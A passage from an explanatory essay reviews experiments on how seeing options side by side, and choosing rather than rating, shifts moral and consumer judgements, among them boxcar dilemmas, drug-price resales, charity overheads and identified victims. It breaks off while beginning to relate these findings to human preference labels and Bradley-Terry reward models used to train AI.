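The model fits these figures only if the number of options people strike out can vary. A player who gives $1 in the first version must have struck out both giving nothing and giving 50 cents. In the second version, the same player strikes out only taking the dollar. In the simplest model in Borah and Garg (2020), an earlier version of *Torn between want and should*, people always strike out exactly one option, so the model would predict a gift of 50 cents in the first version.

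Other economists assume that resisting temptation is what costs people most, rather than giving in to it. In a 2010 model by Jawwad Noor and Norio Takeoka, an option's value falls as the gap between its own appeal and that of the most tempting option on the menu grows. In Borah and Garg's illustration of that model, having no cola is worth 13 before this cost and has a temptation level of 1. A small cola is worth 7 and has a level of 3, and a large cola is worth 2 and has a level of 5. The cost is the square of the gap:

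- Next to a small cola, no cola is worth 13 − (3 − 1)² = 9, which beats 7.
- Next to a large cola, no cola is worth 13 − (5 − 1)² = −3, which loses to 2.

Here the dieter resists the small cola but gives in to the large one, even though it is worse for the diet. Borah and Garg's model predicts that the dieter would resist both. If guilt matters most, people ought to choose a should option over any single temptation, but if willpower matters most, seeing the options together favours the should option only when the temptation is mild.

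## What happens when moral cases themselves are compared?

People often react to a moral problem with a feeling before they have a reason. In *Joint evaluation as a real-world tool for managing emotional assessments of morality* (2011), Bazerman, Gino, Shu and Tsay argue that such feelings inform judgement but can also lead to ethical failures that more analytical thinking would avoid. They recommend that decision makers use joint evaluation to manage these reactions. In a 2015 talk, *The Morality of Joint versus Separate Decisions*, Bazerman restated the argument and proposed that comparison can help people decide in line with their long-term preferences, an aim closer to prudence than to morality.

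Harvard later found that Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the 2011 article, had committed research misconduct, which she denies. The article argues for a method, so its value depends on experiments that test it. Gino co-wrote only one of the experimental papers below, the one on intentions and outcomes.

### Two runaway boxcars

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments about killing one person to save several. Most people say they would flip a switch to divert a runaway train from five people towards one, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop the train, although each act kills one and saves five. Philosophers often explain the difference with the doctrine of double effect, or intention principle, which permits causing a death as a side effect of saving more people, but not using someone's death as the means. Utilitarianism recommends acting in both cases, while the action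 principle, which forbids doing harm whatever the benefits, recommends acting in neither.

Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017) tested which principle people follow when they face two moral cases at once, in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*. In the "drop" case, a boxcar is heading for five workmen, and a switch opens a trap door that drops a large man in front of it. His body slows the boxcar enough for the five to escape. In the "divert" case, a boxcar is heading for three workmen, and a switch sends it down a side track where it kills one. Both cases use a switch, so physical contact can't explain any difference in how people judge them.

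Some participants saw one case and chose between flipping the switch and doing nothing. Others imagined standing between the two tracks, with both boxcars rolling and time to flip only one switch. For the second group, each principle favours a different option.

| Option | Deaths in total | Deaths the person causes | Deaths the person intends | Principle that favours it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
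| Drop | 4 | 1 | 1 | Utilitarianism |
| Divert | 6 | 1 | 0 | Intention principle |
| Do nothing | 8 | 0 | 0 | Action principle |

The first experiment had 300 online participants. Of the 106 who saw only the boxcar case, 80 (75%) would divert the boxcar. Of the 100 who saw only the case of dropping the man, 41% would drop him. Of the 94 who saw both cases, 45% chose to drop the man, 18% to divert the boxcar and 37% to do nothing.

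The fall from 75% to 18% exaggerates how many people changed their minds. Someone who would flip either switch if it were the only one available can flip just one when both are available, and may choose to drop the man because that saves more lives. A fairer benchmark assumes that nobody's views change, that everyone who would drop the man would also divert the boxcar, and that they prefer the drop when both are possible. On those assumptions, 41% would drop the man, 34% would divert the boxcar, and 25% would do nothing.

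The second experiment repeated the first with two new samples. After exclusions, 201 people said what they *would* do and 309 said what they *should* do. For each sample, the table compares the benchmark with what people chose when they saw both cases.

| Sample | Drop: benchmark, actual | Divert: benchmark, actual | Nothing: benchmark, actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First experiment, "would" | 41%, 45% | 34%, 18% | 25%, 37% |
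| Second experiment, "would" | 41%, 43% | 46%, 23% | 13%, 34% |
| Second experiment, "should" | 38%, 46% | 35%, 19% | 27%, 36% |

Comparison roughly halved the share of people who diverted the boxcar in all three samples. The benchmark may understate this reduction, because the expected share would be even higher if some people would drop the man but not divert the boxcar. In the two "would" samples, most of those who gave up diverting seem to have switched to doing nothing. In the "should" sample, they split about evenly between doing nothing and dropping the man.

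So the intention principle had less influence on people's choices, and both of its rivals had more. Barak-Corren and colleagues conclude that comparison pushes people towards either accepting harm for the greater good or never accepting it. The design can't fully establish this. People who dropped the man couldn't say whether diverting was also acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that those who did nothing may have been avoiding a horrible decision rather than following a rule.

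Barak-Corren and colleagues argue that comparison makes people look for a principle they can state. In a 2006 study by Cushman and two co-workers, most people who judged the two classic cases differently could not explain why, and only a small minority clearly appealed to intention. The rule against doing harm was much easier to put into words. This fits the idea that comparison favours considerations people can justify, although here justifying a judgement means having a principle for it, not merely feeling less guilty. Evaluability explains less here, because people who see only one case can already tell that five deaths are worse than one. Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that this is why utilitarian choices rose so little.

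If comparison works by making people think about what they should do, as the want and should account holds, then asking them directly what they should do ought to have a similar effect without any comparison. Among people who saw only the drop case, 38% in the "should" sample said they should drop the man, and 41% in the other sample said they would. Fewer people thought they should divert the boxcar (73%) than said they would (88%). Asking about "should" seems to have made people more reluctant to act, but not more utilitarian. The samples were recruited separately, so this evidence is only suggestive.

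When people had to choose between the two harmful acts, the results looked more utilitarian. Barak-Corren and colleagues told participants who had seen both cases to assume that their first choice was no longer available. Of the 62 people who had first chosen to do nothing, 37 now chose to drop the man, which was more aversive but saved more lives, and 20 chose to divert the boxcar. Adding these answers to everyone else's first choices gives about 65% for the drop in both samples, against 34% for diverting in the "would" sample and 31% in the "should" sample.

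A third experiment, with 330 participants, left out the option of doing nothing from the start. People who saw one case rated from 1 to 10 how moral it would be to flip the switch, and the average was 6.0 for diverting and 5.0 for dropping. People who saw both cases rated which act was more moral, from −5 (drop much better) to 5 (divert much better). Their average was −0.45, a small but statistically significant preference for the drop (p = .035). The two groups also answered different questions, so comparison may not explain the whole reversal.

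Inaction matters more here than in studies of shopping, because refusing both options can be a moral position, whereas few people would rather have no ice cream than either serving. Whether comparison seems to favour saving lives or avoiding doing harm oneself therefore depends partly on whether the experimenter lets people refuse both options.

### Harm done through someone else

In 2005, the drug company Merck sold the rights to two cancer drugs to a smaller company, Ovation, which raised the price so much that some patients' monthly costs rose from $160 to $1,100. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) used this case in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* to study whether people judge a company more leniently when another company does the harm for it.

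In their first scenario, company X either raises the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill or sells the rights to company Y, which raises the price to $15. In two more scenarios, acting through someone else again leads to more harm. A developer either cleans up 40% of the toxic waste on a housing site or sells the land to someone who cleans up none. An electricity producer either increases a factory's pollution by 25% or sells the factory to a company that increases it by 75%.

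People who saw one version rated from 1 to 10 how unethical company X's behaviour was. People who saw both said which version was worse, on a scale from −5 to 5 where positive numbers meant the indirect version was worse.

| Scenario | Participants | Direct, seen alone | Indirect, seen alone | Seen together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drug price | 150 | 6.85 | 5.05 | 0.94 |
| Toxic waste | 165 | 7.09 | 5.80 | 1.17 |
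| Air pollution | 69 | 6.92 | 5.21 | 2.81 |

Every difference is statistically significant. When people compared cases, they gave more weight to the amount of harm and less to the distance between the company and the harm. As with the boxcars, the question changed along with the display.

Using an intermediary can be a legitimate excuse, because the seller of a drug may not know what the buyer will do. Paharia and colleagues tested this by keeping the final price at $9 and varying what company X knew and controlled. In separate evaluation, 518 people in Kentucky gave the direct price rise 7.45. They gave 5.85 to the plain sale, 6.35 to a sale in which X knew that the price would rise, and 6.62 to a contract under which Y sold the drug for X at the higher price. They still judged X less harshly under the contract than when it raised the price itself, although X had planned everything.

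Another 43 people, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rated all four versions together on the same scale. They still judged the plain sale more leniently than the direct rise (4.56 against 5.92), but they judged the sale almost as harshly as the direct rise when X knew about the increase (5.77) or controlled it (5.76). Comparison thus removed most of the unreasonable leniency and left the reasonable leniency in place. This result is more precise than the reversals, and the scale can't explain it. But the two groups came from different places, and 43 people are too few to rule out a small remaining leniency.

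Paharia and colleagues also suspected that people who see only the sale don't wonder why the company sold. In an experiment with 142 participants, one group read that the company might have wanted to avoid bad publicity, then rated the sale 5.42 for unethicality. Another group, who read about this motive only after rating the sale, gave it 4.40. The direct price rise got 6.36. Prompting people to think about motives therefore had part of the effect of a comparison, even though they saw only one case.

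### Overheads and lives saved

A charity that spends a lot on administration can still save more lives per dollar than one that spends little, but many donors dislike high overheads. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) asked 94 Americans how much they would give to one or both of two hypothetical charities. For every $1,000 in donations, charity A spent $600 on administration and saved five lives, while charity B spent $50 and saved two.

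People who saw one charity would give B $254 on average and A $156. People who saw both would give A $310 and B $102, putting more weight on lives saved and less on low overheads. This is a cleaner test than most of the others because everyone stated a sum of money, although people who saw both charities could give at most $500 in total. Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, repeated the study with charities for people and for animals, and also found that people who saw both options gave according to cost-effectiveness.

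Overheads might matter only as a clue to how much good a charity does. If so, people who ignored them did not give up a moral consideration. In a second study, with 201 participants, Caviola and colleagues varied overheads but kept the number of lives saved at five. All joint evaluators also saw a charity that spent 5% on overheads and saved two lives.

| Overheads of the charity that saved five lives | Gift when seen alone | Gift when seen with the other charity | Gift to the other charity |
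|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | $284 | $358 | $60 |
| 30% | $192 | $294 | $143 |
| 90% | $117 | $241 | $161 |

People who saw only the charity that saved two lives would give it $316, so in separate evaluation a charity received nothing extra for saving three more lives. In joint evaluation the charity that saved more lives always received more, though with 90% overheads the difference was not quite significant (p = .06). Overheads reduced donations to it even when donors could see exactly how many lives it saved. Caviola and colleagues suggest that donors may find a gift morally purer when more of it reaches people in need, but they can't rule out that donors took high overheads as a sign of waste or corruption.

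The shift was weaker for climate charities. Among 84 participants, when each charity was seen alone, one that cut 500 tons of carbon dioxide with 60% overheads received $129, while one that cut 200 tons with 5% overheads received $230. When the two were seen together, they received $240 and $181 respectively, but this difference was not significant.

A fourth study suggests that people found the number of lives hard to judge. In it, 143 people considered one charity, described as saving either "2 lives" or two out of every ten people at risk. The second description lowered the average gift from $287 to $224, even though people had no other charity to compare it with. A standard for judging the number two was enough to reduce giving, without people having to become more reflective or less emotional.

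### One child or seven

Feelings have a clearer role in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005). Kogut and Ritov paid Israeli students 20 shekels for an unrelated experiment, then invited them to donate some of it to children with a life-threatening illness. The drug needed would cost 1.5 million shekels, whether for one child or the whole group. In the first experiment, 153 students read about either one child or eight. When they saw names, ages and pictures, the single child received an average of 10.7 shekels and the group 5.0. Without these details, the group received slightly more, 8.2 against 6.6.

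The second experiment compared one identified child with a group of seven others. Some students saw only the child and others only the group. A third set saw both and could give to either, both or neither. The rest saw both but could give to only one.

| What students could do | Average gift to the child | Average gift to the group |
|---|---:|---:|
| See one, give to it | 9.50 | 5.60 |
| See both, give freely | 2.45 | 3.04 |
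| See both, give to only one | 2.29 | 5.29 |

Seeing the child and the group together removed the child's advantage, but only the students who had to choose between them clearly favoured the group. When students could give freely, 20 of the 37 donors gave the same amount to each. Kogut and Ritov report that 43 of the 62 students who had to choose preferred the group and 19 preferred the child. These numbers must include students who gave nothing, because Kogut and Ritov's percentages imply that only about 28 gave to the group and 14 to the child, which is still a ratio of about two to one.

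When people compared the options, the number of children mattered more and sympathy for a particular child mattered less. A third experiment supports the idea that the single child's advantage had come from sympathy. Students who read about a gifted child from a poor family reported more sympathy for one identified child than for an identified group (5.6 against 4.3 out of 7), and the pattern in their hypothetical donations was no longer significant once Kogut and Ritov adjusted for sympathy. Students rated their sympathy after deciding what to give, so some may have reported feelings that matched their donation.

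This result fits the 2011 argument best. An emotional response to one face led people to give less to seven children than to one, and comparing the two cases weakened that tendency. But only about 30 students saw each case alone in the second experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Good intentions with bad results

Suppose one colleague tries to divide a bonus fairly but makes a mistake that leaves you with less, and another tries to cheat you but accidentally leaves you with more. Most people would presumably say the first behaved better. *Overcoming the outcome bias* (Sezer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied cases like this because people often judge others too much by results and too little by intentions. The researchers expected joint evaluation to reduce this bias.

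Comparing moral cases side by side had the opposite effect. Participants evaluated someone with fair intentions whose actions turned out badly, someone with selfish intentions whose actions turned out well, or both, and outcomes influenced them more when they saw the two people together. In further experiments, participants who evaluated people separately paid more attention to intentions when they rewarded and punished them and when they judged how valuable it would be to deal with them again. Those who evaluated investment managers separately were also less swayed by outcomes when they recommended how to allocate money among them.

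In a final experiment, drawing joint evaluators' attention to intentions before they learned the outcomes helped them overcome the bias. Sezer and colleagues conclude that comparison had made it harder to attend to intentions. When two cases are side by side, a difference in results may be so easy to see that people neglect what each person was trying to do.

Gino is a co-author of this paper. On Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Gino report who collected the data, the other three authors state that she was not involved in collecting data for any of the five experiments. In a message dated August 2023, they add that Sezer and Zhang collected and analysed all the data and that only those two had access to the surveys and data files. These statements are not an independent check of the results.

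The finding fits poorly with the view that comparison brings out what people think they should value. Sezer and colleagues treat the focus on outcomes as a mistake, so by their standard comparison made moral judgement worse. The finding also fits poorly with the suggestion by Paharia and colleagues that comparison makes people think about a company's motives. In their three main scenarios, however, the company with the more dubious motive also caused more harm, so attention to either would have produced the same answer. When Sezer and colleagues set intentions against outcomes, people who compared the cases gave more weight to outcomes.

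### Different moral considerations, or more morality?

These experiments support the view that comparison changes which moral considerations affect people's judgments. People usually gave more weight to outcomes, such as lives, prices or pollution. The considerations they gave less weight to varied a good deal, and some are easier to defend than others. Few people would defend judging a company less harshly because it hired someone else to do the harm, but many philosophers defend the distinction between intending a death and foreseeing it.

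The evidence is too limited to conclude that comparison makes people utilitarian. Nearly all the researchers set a better outcome against something else, so outcomes had the best chance of gaining from comparison. The boxcar experiments also let people refuse harm altogether, and that option gained too. A broader test would compare moral considerations that don't concern outcomes, such as a broken promise and an act of disloyalty that do equal damage.

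Greater attention to outcomes can also make decisions fairer. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, found that evaluators focused more on individual performance when they judged people jointly, and more on group stereotypes when they judged them separately. Comparison therefore made the treatment of men and women fairer and also earned the most money, whereas in the earlier experiments on pay it favoured money at the expense of equality. An employer who compares candidates may treat them more fairly simply because relying on stereotypes loses money.

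It is harder to say whether comparison also changes how much morality counts, because most of these participants gave up nothing when they condemned an imaginary drug company or made a hypothetical donation. A proper test needs to set a moral consideration against the participant's own interests.

Kogut and Ritov's students had real money at stake. Those who saw only the single child gave 9.50 shekels on average, and 16% gave nothing. Those who saw only the group gave 5.60. Those who saw both the child and the group gave 5.49 in total when they could give freely and 7.58 when they had to choose, and 37% of them gave nothing. Comparison directed more of the money to the group, but it did not make students more generous than those who saw only the child, or clearly less generous than those who saw only the group.

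Paharia and colleagues' last experiment comes closest to an everyday temptation, although it was hypothetical. They asked 743 people to rate, from 0 (not likely) to 10 (very likely), how likely they would be to hire a cleaner for less than the $8 minimum wage. The options were to hire a worker directly for $7 an hour or to pay a firm $6.50 an hour for one of its workers.

| Option | Seen alone | Seen together |
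|---|---:|---:|
| Hire a worker directly for $7 | 3.05 | 3.92 |
| Pay a firm $6.50 an hour | 3.61 | 3.44 |

The preference reversed as predicted, though the difference in separate evaluation was borderline (p = .06). Paharia and colleagues attribute the reversal to a greater focus on consequences. But people were barely less willing to use the firm when they saw the options side by side. Nearly all of the change came from a greater willingness to underpay a worker directly. That increase is clear from the published averages (p ≈ .004, assuming the two separate groups were equal in size). The $7 wage was still below the minimum, but it may have looked decent next to $6.50, much as a small cola looks more acceptable to a dieter when a large one is also on the menu.

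## Does choosing differ from rating even when the display is the same?

In the study of underpaid cleaners, everyone answered on the same scale from 0 to 10, so a change of scale can't explain the reversal. In the neighbours' dispute, participants picked one of two settlements when they saw both, but rated each settlement when they saw it alone. If people favour money when choosing and equality when rating, their preference could have reversed even if they had always seen both settlements.

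### Which studies kept the scale constant?

All five founding experiments changed the question along with the display. Several later studies did not, and the table lists the main ones.

| Study | Answer in both modes | What gained from comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicants, 1996 | Salary | Programming experience |
| CD changers, 1996 | Price | Sound quality |
| Music dictionaries, 1996 | Price | Number of entries |
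| Restaurant desserts, 2005 | An order | The low-fat option |
| One sick child or several, 2005 | Donation | Number of children |
| Underpaid cleaners, 2009 | Likelihood of hiring | The option with the higher wage |
| Charities with high or low overheads, 2014 | Donation | Lives saved |

The dessert result is statistically weak, but the other results leave little doubt that the display can matter by itself. They support the want/should account less than one might expect. There is no agreement on which job applicant or CD changer is the "want" option, and the donation studies compare two ways of helping others. Only the cleaner study sets the participant's own money against someone else's pay. The account was first based on conflicts between a larger payoff and equal treatment, and in those conflicts the change of question from rating to choosing could still explain some or all of the result.

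### The most important attribute wins choices

In 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic asked people about two candidates for a job as a production engineer. Candidate A scored 86 for technical knowledge and 76 for human relations. Candidate B scored 78 and 91. As Hsee and colleagues describe the study, most people asked to choose picked A. In a second task, called matching, one of the four scores was missing, and people filled in the number that would make the candidates equally attractive. Their answers typically implied they would have preferred B.

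Suppose B's technical score is missing and someone fills in 75 to make B as good as A, who has 86 for technical knowledge and 76 for human relations. That person thinks 75 and 91 is as good as A's scores, so the real B, with 78 and 91, must be better than A. The answer also implies that losing 11 technical points is balanced by gaining 15 human relations points, which makes a technical point worth about 1.4 human relations points. Yet the same person can easily choose A over B, which makes sense only if a technical point is worth more than 15/8, or about 1.9, human relations points.

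Everyone in this study considered the two candidates together, so the evaluation mode can't explain the difference. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic attributed it to the prominence effect, in which the most important attribute counts for more in choice than in matching. People who choose can pick the candidate with the better technical score, since that matters most for an engineer, while people who match have to work out how much of one score makes up for the other. Slovic had found in 1975 that after people adjusted two options until they were equally attractive, they tended to choose the one that was better on the more important attribute, rather than choosing at random.

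*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (Fischer and Hawkins, 1993) extended the result to other kinds of answer. People judged pairs of options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. They favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose, or said how strongly they preferred one option, than when they matched the options or stated an equivalent sum of money. Ratings fell in between. Fischer and Hawkins argue that qualitative questions, such as which option is better, prompt qualitative strategies, while questions that ask for a number prompt trade-offs.

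When money is the most important attribute, the prominence and compatibility effects oppose each other, because compatibility gives money more weight when people state a price and prominence gives it more weight when they choose. Fischer and Hawkins found that prominence was much stronger than compatibility in decisions that don't involve risk.

Prominence could therefore produce the 1992 reversal without any want or should self, provided that participants considered their own payoff more important than equality. But the size of the reversal suggests that prominence isn't the whole explanation. If ratings fall between choices and stated contributions in how much weight they give the more important attribute, switching from choosing to rating should shift preferences less than switching from choosing to stating a contribution. Yet the share favouring the larger payoff fell by at least 46 percentage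 points in the neighbours' dispute, while the shifts between choices and contributions in the study of good causes were between 19 and 28 points. The materials differ too much for a strict comparison. Still, either seeing the settlements together probably contributed to the reversal, or the rating task affected people in a way that prominence doesn't explain.

Rating and choosing may also be more alike than the confound suggests. The psychologist Marcus Selart illustrated the prominence effect with choices, decisions to accept an option, and preference ratings, and contrasted all three with matching. He had people think aloud to see whether they processed the information differently. If prominence affects all three tasks about equally, it can't explain much of a reversal between choosing and rating.

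Another reason the prominence effect and the should account are hard to tell apart is that the attribute people consider most important is often the one they think they ought to act on. Both accounts then predict that a should option will do well when people choose between two options shown side by side. The predictions differ when people rate the two options instead. The should account predicts that the should option will keep most of its advantage, because people can still compare. But if choosing gives the most important attribute its extra weight, as the prominence effect suggests, the should option would lose some of that advantage.

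### Two microwave ovens

Nowlis and Simonson (1997), in *Attribute–Task Compatibility as a Determinant of Consumer Preference Reversals*, found large differences between choosing and rating. In one experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe, some people chose from a set of products, while others saw the whole set and rated how likely they would be to buy each one. The choosers preferred cheap products of lower quality, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, and the raters favoured more expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic.

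Nowlis and Simonson distinguish two kinds of attribute. A comparable attribute, such as price, is easy to compare precisely, as when one oven costs $40 less than another. An enriched attribute, such as a brand name, is harder to compare but means more on its own. Someone who knows Panasonic can form an impression of its oven without looking at any other, but can't put a number on how much better Panasonic is than Goldstar. Nowlis and Simonson propose that comparable attributes count for more when people choose, and enriched ones when people rate.

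Evaluability does not explain this result well. Telling people that microwave ovens cost between $99 and $299 did not reduce the difference between choosing and rating, whereas giving the range had removed Hsee's reversal for CD changers. Hsee and colleagues reply that most shoppers already know roughly what a microwave costs. A gap of $40 may also look smaller against a range of $200. They accept that this kind of reversal comes from the scale and needs its own explanation.

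The want and should labels don't fit the ovens any better. Saving $40 may be prudent, but buying an oven that works well for longer may be too. The prominence effect fits only if most of the shoppers cared more about price than quality.

The study also raises a problem for holding the evaluation mode constant. Nowlis and Simonson describe rating as the separate evaluation of individual products, although all the products were in view. Someone rating ovens can look at one, write a number, and move on, and the experimenter doesn't control whether they compare it with the others. A joint display with ratings may therefore produce judgements somewhere between joint and separate evaluation. Recording where people look before they answer would show how often they go back and forth between the products.

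An ethical attribute could be easy or hard to compare. A promise to give 10% of the price to charity is easy to compare with a promise to give 5%. A company's reputation for treating its workers well is harder to compare, much like a brand name. If Nowlis and Simonson are right, choosing should favour the larger donation and rating should favour the better reputation, even though both attributes concern the welfare of others.

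### When an option is hard to place on the scale

Pricing an option also means comparing it with sums of money. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, show that the difficulty of this comparison can cause reversals.

Their starting point is that comparisons are hard when they involve large trade-offs. One of their examples is a choice of phone plans. A plan at $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte is easy to compare with one at $10.95 and $4.45, because the monthly fees are nearly the same and the first has much cheaper data. A plan at $32 a month and $1.60 per gigabyte is harder to compare with the $10.95 plan. It is cheaper only for someone who uses more than about 7.4 gigabytes a month. In the model, the ease of comparing options x and y rises with the ratio

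|v(x) − v(y)| / d(x, y),

where v is an option's value to the person and d measures how different the two options' features are. Comparison is easiest when one option is at least as good in every respect.

When people choose between two options, difficulty makes their choices noisier but doesn't bias them towards either option. But when people price an option and can't tell how it compares with a list of prices, they tend to give an answer too close to the middle of the list. This can explain the old reversals with gambles. A bet that almost always pays is similar to a sure sum, so people price it fairly accurately. A long shot is hard to compare with a sure sum, so people price it too high, nearer the middle of the list, and may price it above a bet that they would choose over it.

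If so, changing the units of the answer should remove the reversal. When Shubatt and Yang asked people to value gambles as a probability of winning instead of a sum of money, the overall reversal between valuation and choice disappeared. They also found reversals with delayed payments, which disappeared when people gave their valuations as a length of time. In separate tests of choice, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on a repeated problem with the most complex trade-offs than on one with the least complex.

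The same mechanism might affect ratings of settlements, although these experiments did not involve fairness or morality. The $600 and $800 settlement combines a good payoff with an unwelcome inequality, so it may be harder to rate than $500 each. Suppose someone would rate the unequal settlement 8 out of 10 and the equal one 7 if judging were effortless. If difficulty moves the first rating halfway towards the midpoint of 5, and the second only a tenth of the way, the ratings become 6.5 and 6.8. The person would then rate the equal settlement higher but still choose the unequal one.

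Unlike the others, this explanation predicts that the reversal will depend on whether people rate the settlements as good or bad. The pull towards the middle lowers good ratings and raises bad ones, so it could lower the unequal settlement's rating only if people found both settlements fairly acceptable. In some versions of the 1992 study, the neighbours were dividing a tax bill, which people might rate below the midpoint. If they did, the pull should raise the rating of whichever division was harder to judge. A reversal of the same size and direction for bills and for sale money would count against comparison difficulty as the main cause.

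A reversal between choosing and pricing is therefore weak evidence of two selves. In Shubatt and Yang's account, people with a single stable preference can give conflicting answers because one question is harder for them than the other.

### Ethical attributes and the form of the question

Moral considerations seem to count for little when people name a price. *Response mode effects and moral values* (Irwin and Baron, 2001) reports five studies of how much weight people gave to the moral attributes of products. Judgements without a price, such as ratings of how likely people were to buy a product, reflected their stated moral attitudes better than prices did. Prices for a product as a whole were especially unlikely to reflect moral considerations. This agrees with the earlier study of clean air and video recorders, which Irwin also worked on.

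But a question that brings out moral attitudes may also exaggerate them. Devinney, Auger and Eckhardt (2006) write that it is easy to imagine up to half of the population being ready to change what they buy to support causes they endorse, but measures of behaviour suggest otherwise. One Australian in their study of eight countries said that "morals stop at the pocketbook". Two of the three also compared ordinary survey questions about buying intentions with estimates of how much people would pay for a product's social attributes, in a setting where no answer was the socially acceptable one. The survey questions considerably overstated people's intentions.

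In these findings, ethics counts for more in ratings than in measures that involve money. Irwin and Baron judge answers by how closely they match people's moral attitudes, whereas Devinney and colleagues judge them by how closely they match people's purchases. Someone may sincerely believe that child labour is wrong and still buy the cheaper shoes, so their rating can honestly reflect what they believe without predicting what they buy. The survey questions also differed from the trade-offs in more than the kind of answer. They let people say they cared about working conditions without considering how much more they would have to pay, which the trade-offs made them consider.

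Even two ways of choosing can lead people to weigh ethics differently. In 2009, Julie Irwin and Rebecca Naylor found that people who narrowed down a set of products by excluding the ones they didn't want gave more weight to ethical attributes than people who did so by including the ones they wanted. Both groups saw all the options and neither had to give a number, so the difference can't be explained by joint versus separate evaluation, or by choosing versus rating. Perhaps people see an ethical failing as a reason to rule a product out but don't see ordinary decency as a reason to pick one. Similarly, guilt in Borah and Garg's model only rules options out.

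In other cases, having to choose may leave moral considerations with almost no influence. Slovic has used the prominence effect to explain why governments that claim to value foreign lives highly often fail to protect people from mass killing. When saving lives abroad appears to conflict with national security, security is easier to defend, so officials tend to put it first. The same officials might rate saving lives very highly if asked about it alone. Many things influence foreign policy, so it is hard to show that prominence caused a particular failure to act. But the argument implies that choosing helps moral considerations only when they are what people can most easily defend, a condition that is easy to miss in the clean air example.

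### A moral comparison on one scale

*Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) is a useful check because participants rated decisions on the same eight-point approval scale in both modes. In one problem, a disease will kill 600 children unless the government vaccinates them, but the vaccine will kill 480. One official refuses to kill any children with the vaccine, and all 600 die. Another compares the number of deaths and goes ahead with the vaccination. The other six problems had the same structure and concerned birds, dolphins, fish, trees, jobs and the poor.

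Forty-eight undergraduates rated the officials' decisions one at a time. About two months later, 32 of them returned and rated the decisions with both officials on the page. Bartels also asked which harms participants would never accept, however great the benefits. Psychologists call these commitments protected values.

When participants judged one decision at a time, protected values clearly affected their ratings. Where participants had no such value, they rated the official who acted 5.39 on average and the one who did nothing 4.17. Where they did have one, the averages were 4.30 and 4.07. When participants saw both decisions, they strongly preferred action in all seven problems, with or without a protected value. Comparing the decisions seems to have made the distinction between doing harm and allowing it matter less, and the scale can't explain this change.

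Participants who saw only the decision to vaccinate had already read that 600 children would otherwise die, so they could judge the number 480 without seeing the other official's decision. The comparison probably affected what they paid attention to more than what they knew. But everyone made the joint ratings second, and no group repeated the separate ratings after two months. The average separate ratings also already favoured action, so the comparison strengthened that preference but didn't reverse it.

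What people are asked to focus on affects these judgements too. In 2007, Bartels and Douglas Medin found that people with protected values seemed less concerned about consequences than others when a procedure drew attention to whether to take a harmful action. When a procedure instead drew attention to the losses such actions would prevent, people with such values seemed more concerned than others. Someone who cares deeply about fish may be especially unwilling to kill them and also especially anxious to save as many as possible. Which concern appears depends on the question, so a single format gives an incomplete picture of that person's morality.

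### The four cells

To separate the effect of the display from the effect of the answer, an experiment needs four groups.

| | Both options in view | One option in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice** | Pick one of the two | Accept or reject it |
| **Rating** | Rate each option | Rate it |

The experiment about neighbours covered only the top left and bottom right cells. The job-offer study came closer to a clean test because it covered both cells in the top row.

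Here are some invented results, where each figure is the share of people who favour the should option.

| | Both options in view | One option in view |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Choice** | 70% | 50% |
| **Rating** | 60% | 40% |

The 1992 design would compare 70% with 40%, a shift of 30 points. The full table shows that 20 of those points come from the display and 10 from the switch between choosing and rating. If instead the top left cell were 70% and the other three about 40%, neither seeing both options nor making a decision would be enough on its own to produce the shift. People would favour the should option only when they had to give up one option to get the other, as we would expect if the explicit trade-off is what matters.

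In the right-hand column, each person sees only one option, so nobody states a preference between the two. One solution is to pair people at random, one who saw the should option and one who saw the want option, and calculate how often the first gives the more favourable answer, counting ties as half. For decisions to accept or reject, this score is 50% plus half the difference in acceptance rates. If 80% accept the should option and 60% accept the want option, the score is 60%. But if everyone would accept either option, the score is 50% no matter which they prefer. The rating row is therefore better for testing the effect of the display, and the left-hand column is better for comparing choosing with rating.

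Ratings can also show changes in appeal that choices may not. Hsee and colleagues mention work by Hsee and France Leclerc in which low-quality products were more attractive in joint than in separate evaluation, while high-quality products were less attractive. The products' relative appeal stayed the same, so counting choices could have missed the change. With moral options, it matters whether comparison makes the ethical option more attractive or only makes the other one less attractive.

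An experiment on ethical attributes also needs two precautions. Rejecting a single option is a form of exclusion, so participants in the accept-or-reject cell may give ethics extra weight for the reason Irwin and Naylor found. Researchers could check this by asking half of these participants whether they would accept the option and the other half whether they would rule it out. The ethical information must also be clearly visible in every cell. Kristine Ehrich and Julie Irwin found in 2005 that people tend not to ask for such information when it is missing, so leaving it out would make people look less concerned about ethics than they are.

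## What does the theory predict for labels used to train AI?

Pairwise preference labels and absolute ratings of single answers differ on both dimensions of the four-cell table, so if they give different results, the cause could be the display, the switch between choosing and rating, or both. AI training adds another possible cause, because developers process the two kinds of label with different mathematics, and each kind records something the other omits.

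### From labels to scores

Human raters can't judge every answer that a language model writes during training. Developers therefore use raters' labels to train a reward model, which can score any answer, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its InstructGPT models. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt (the user's request), and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers yielded 36 pairs.

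Pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit naturally into statistical models of choice, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)]).

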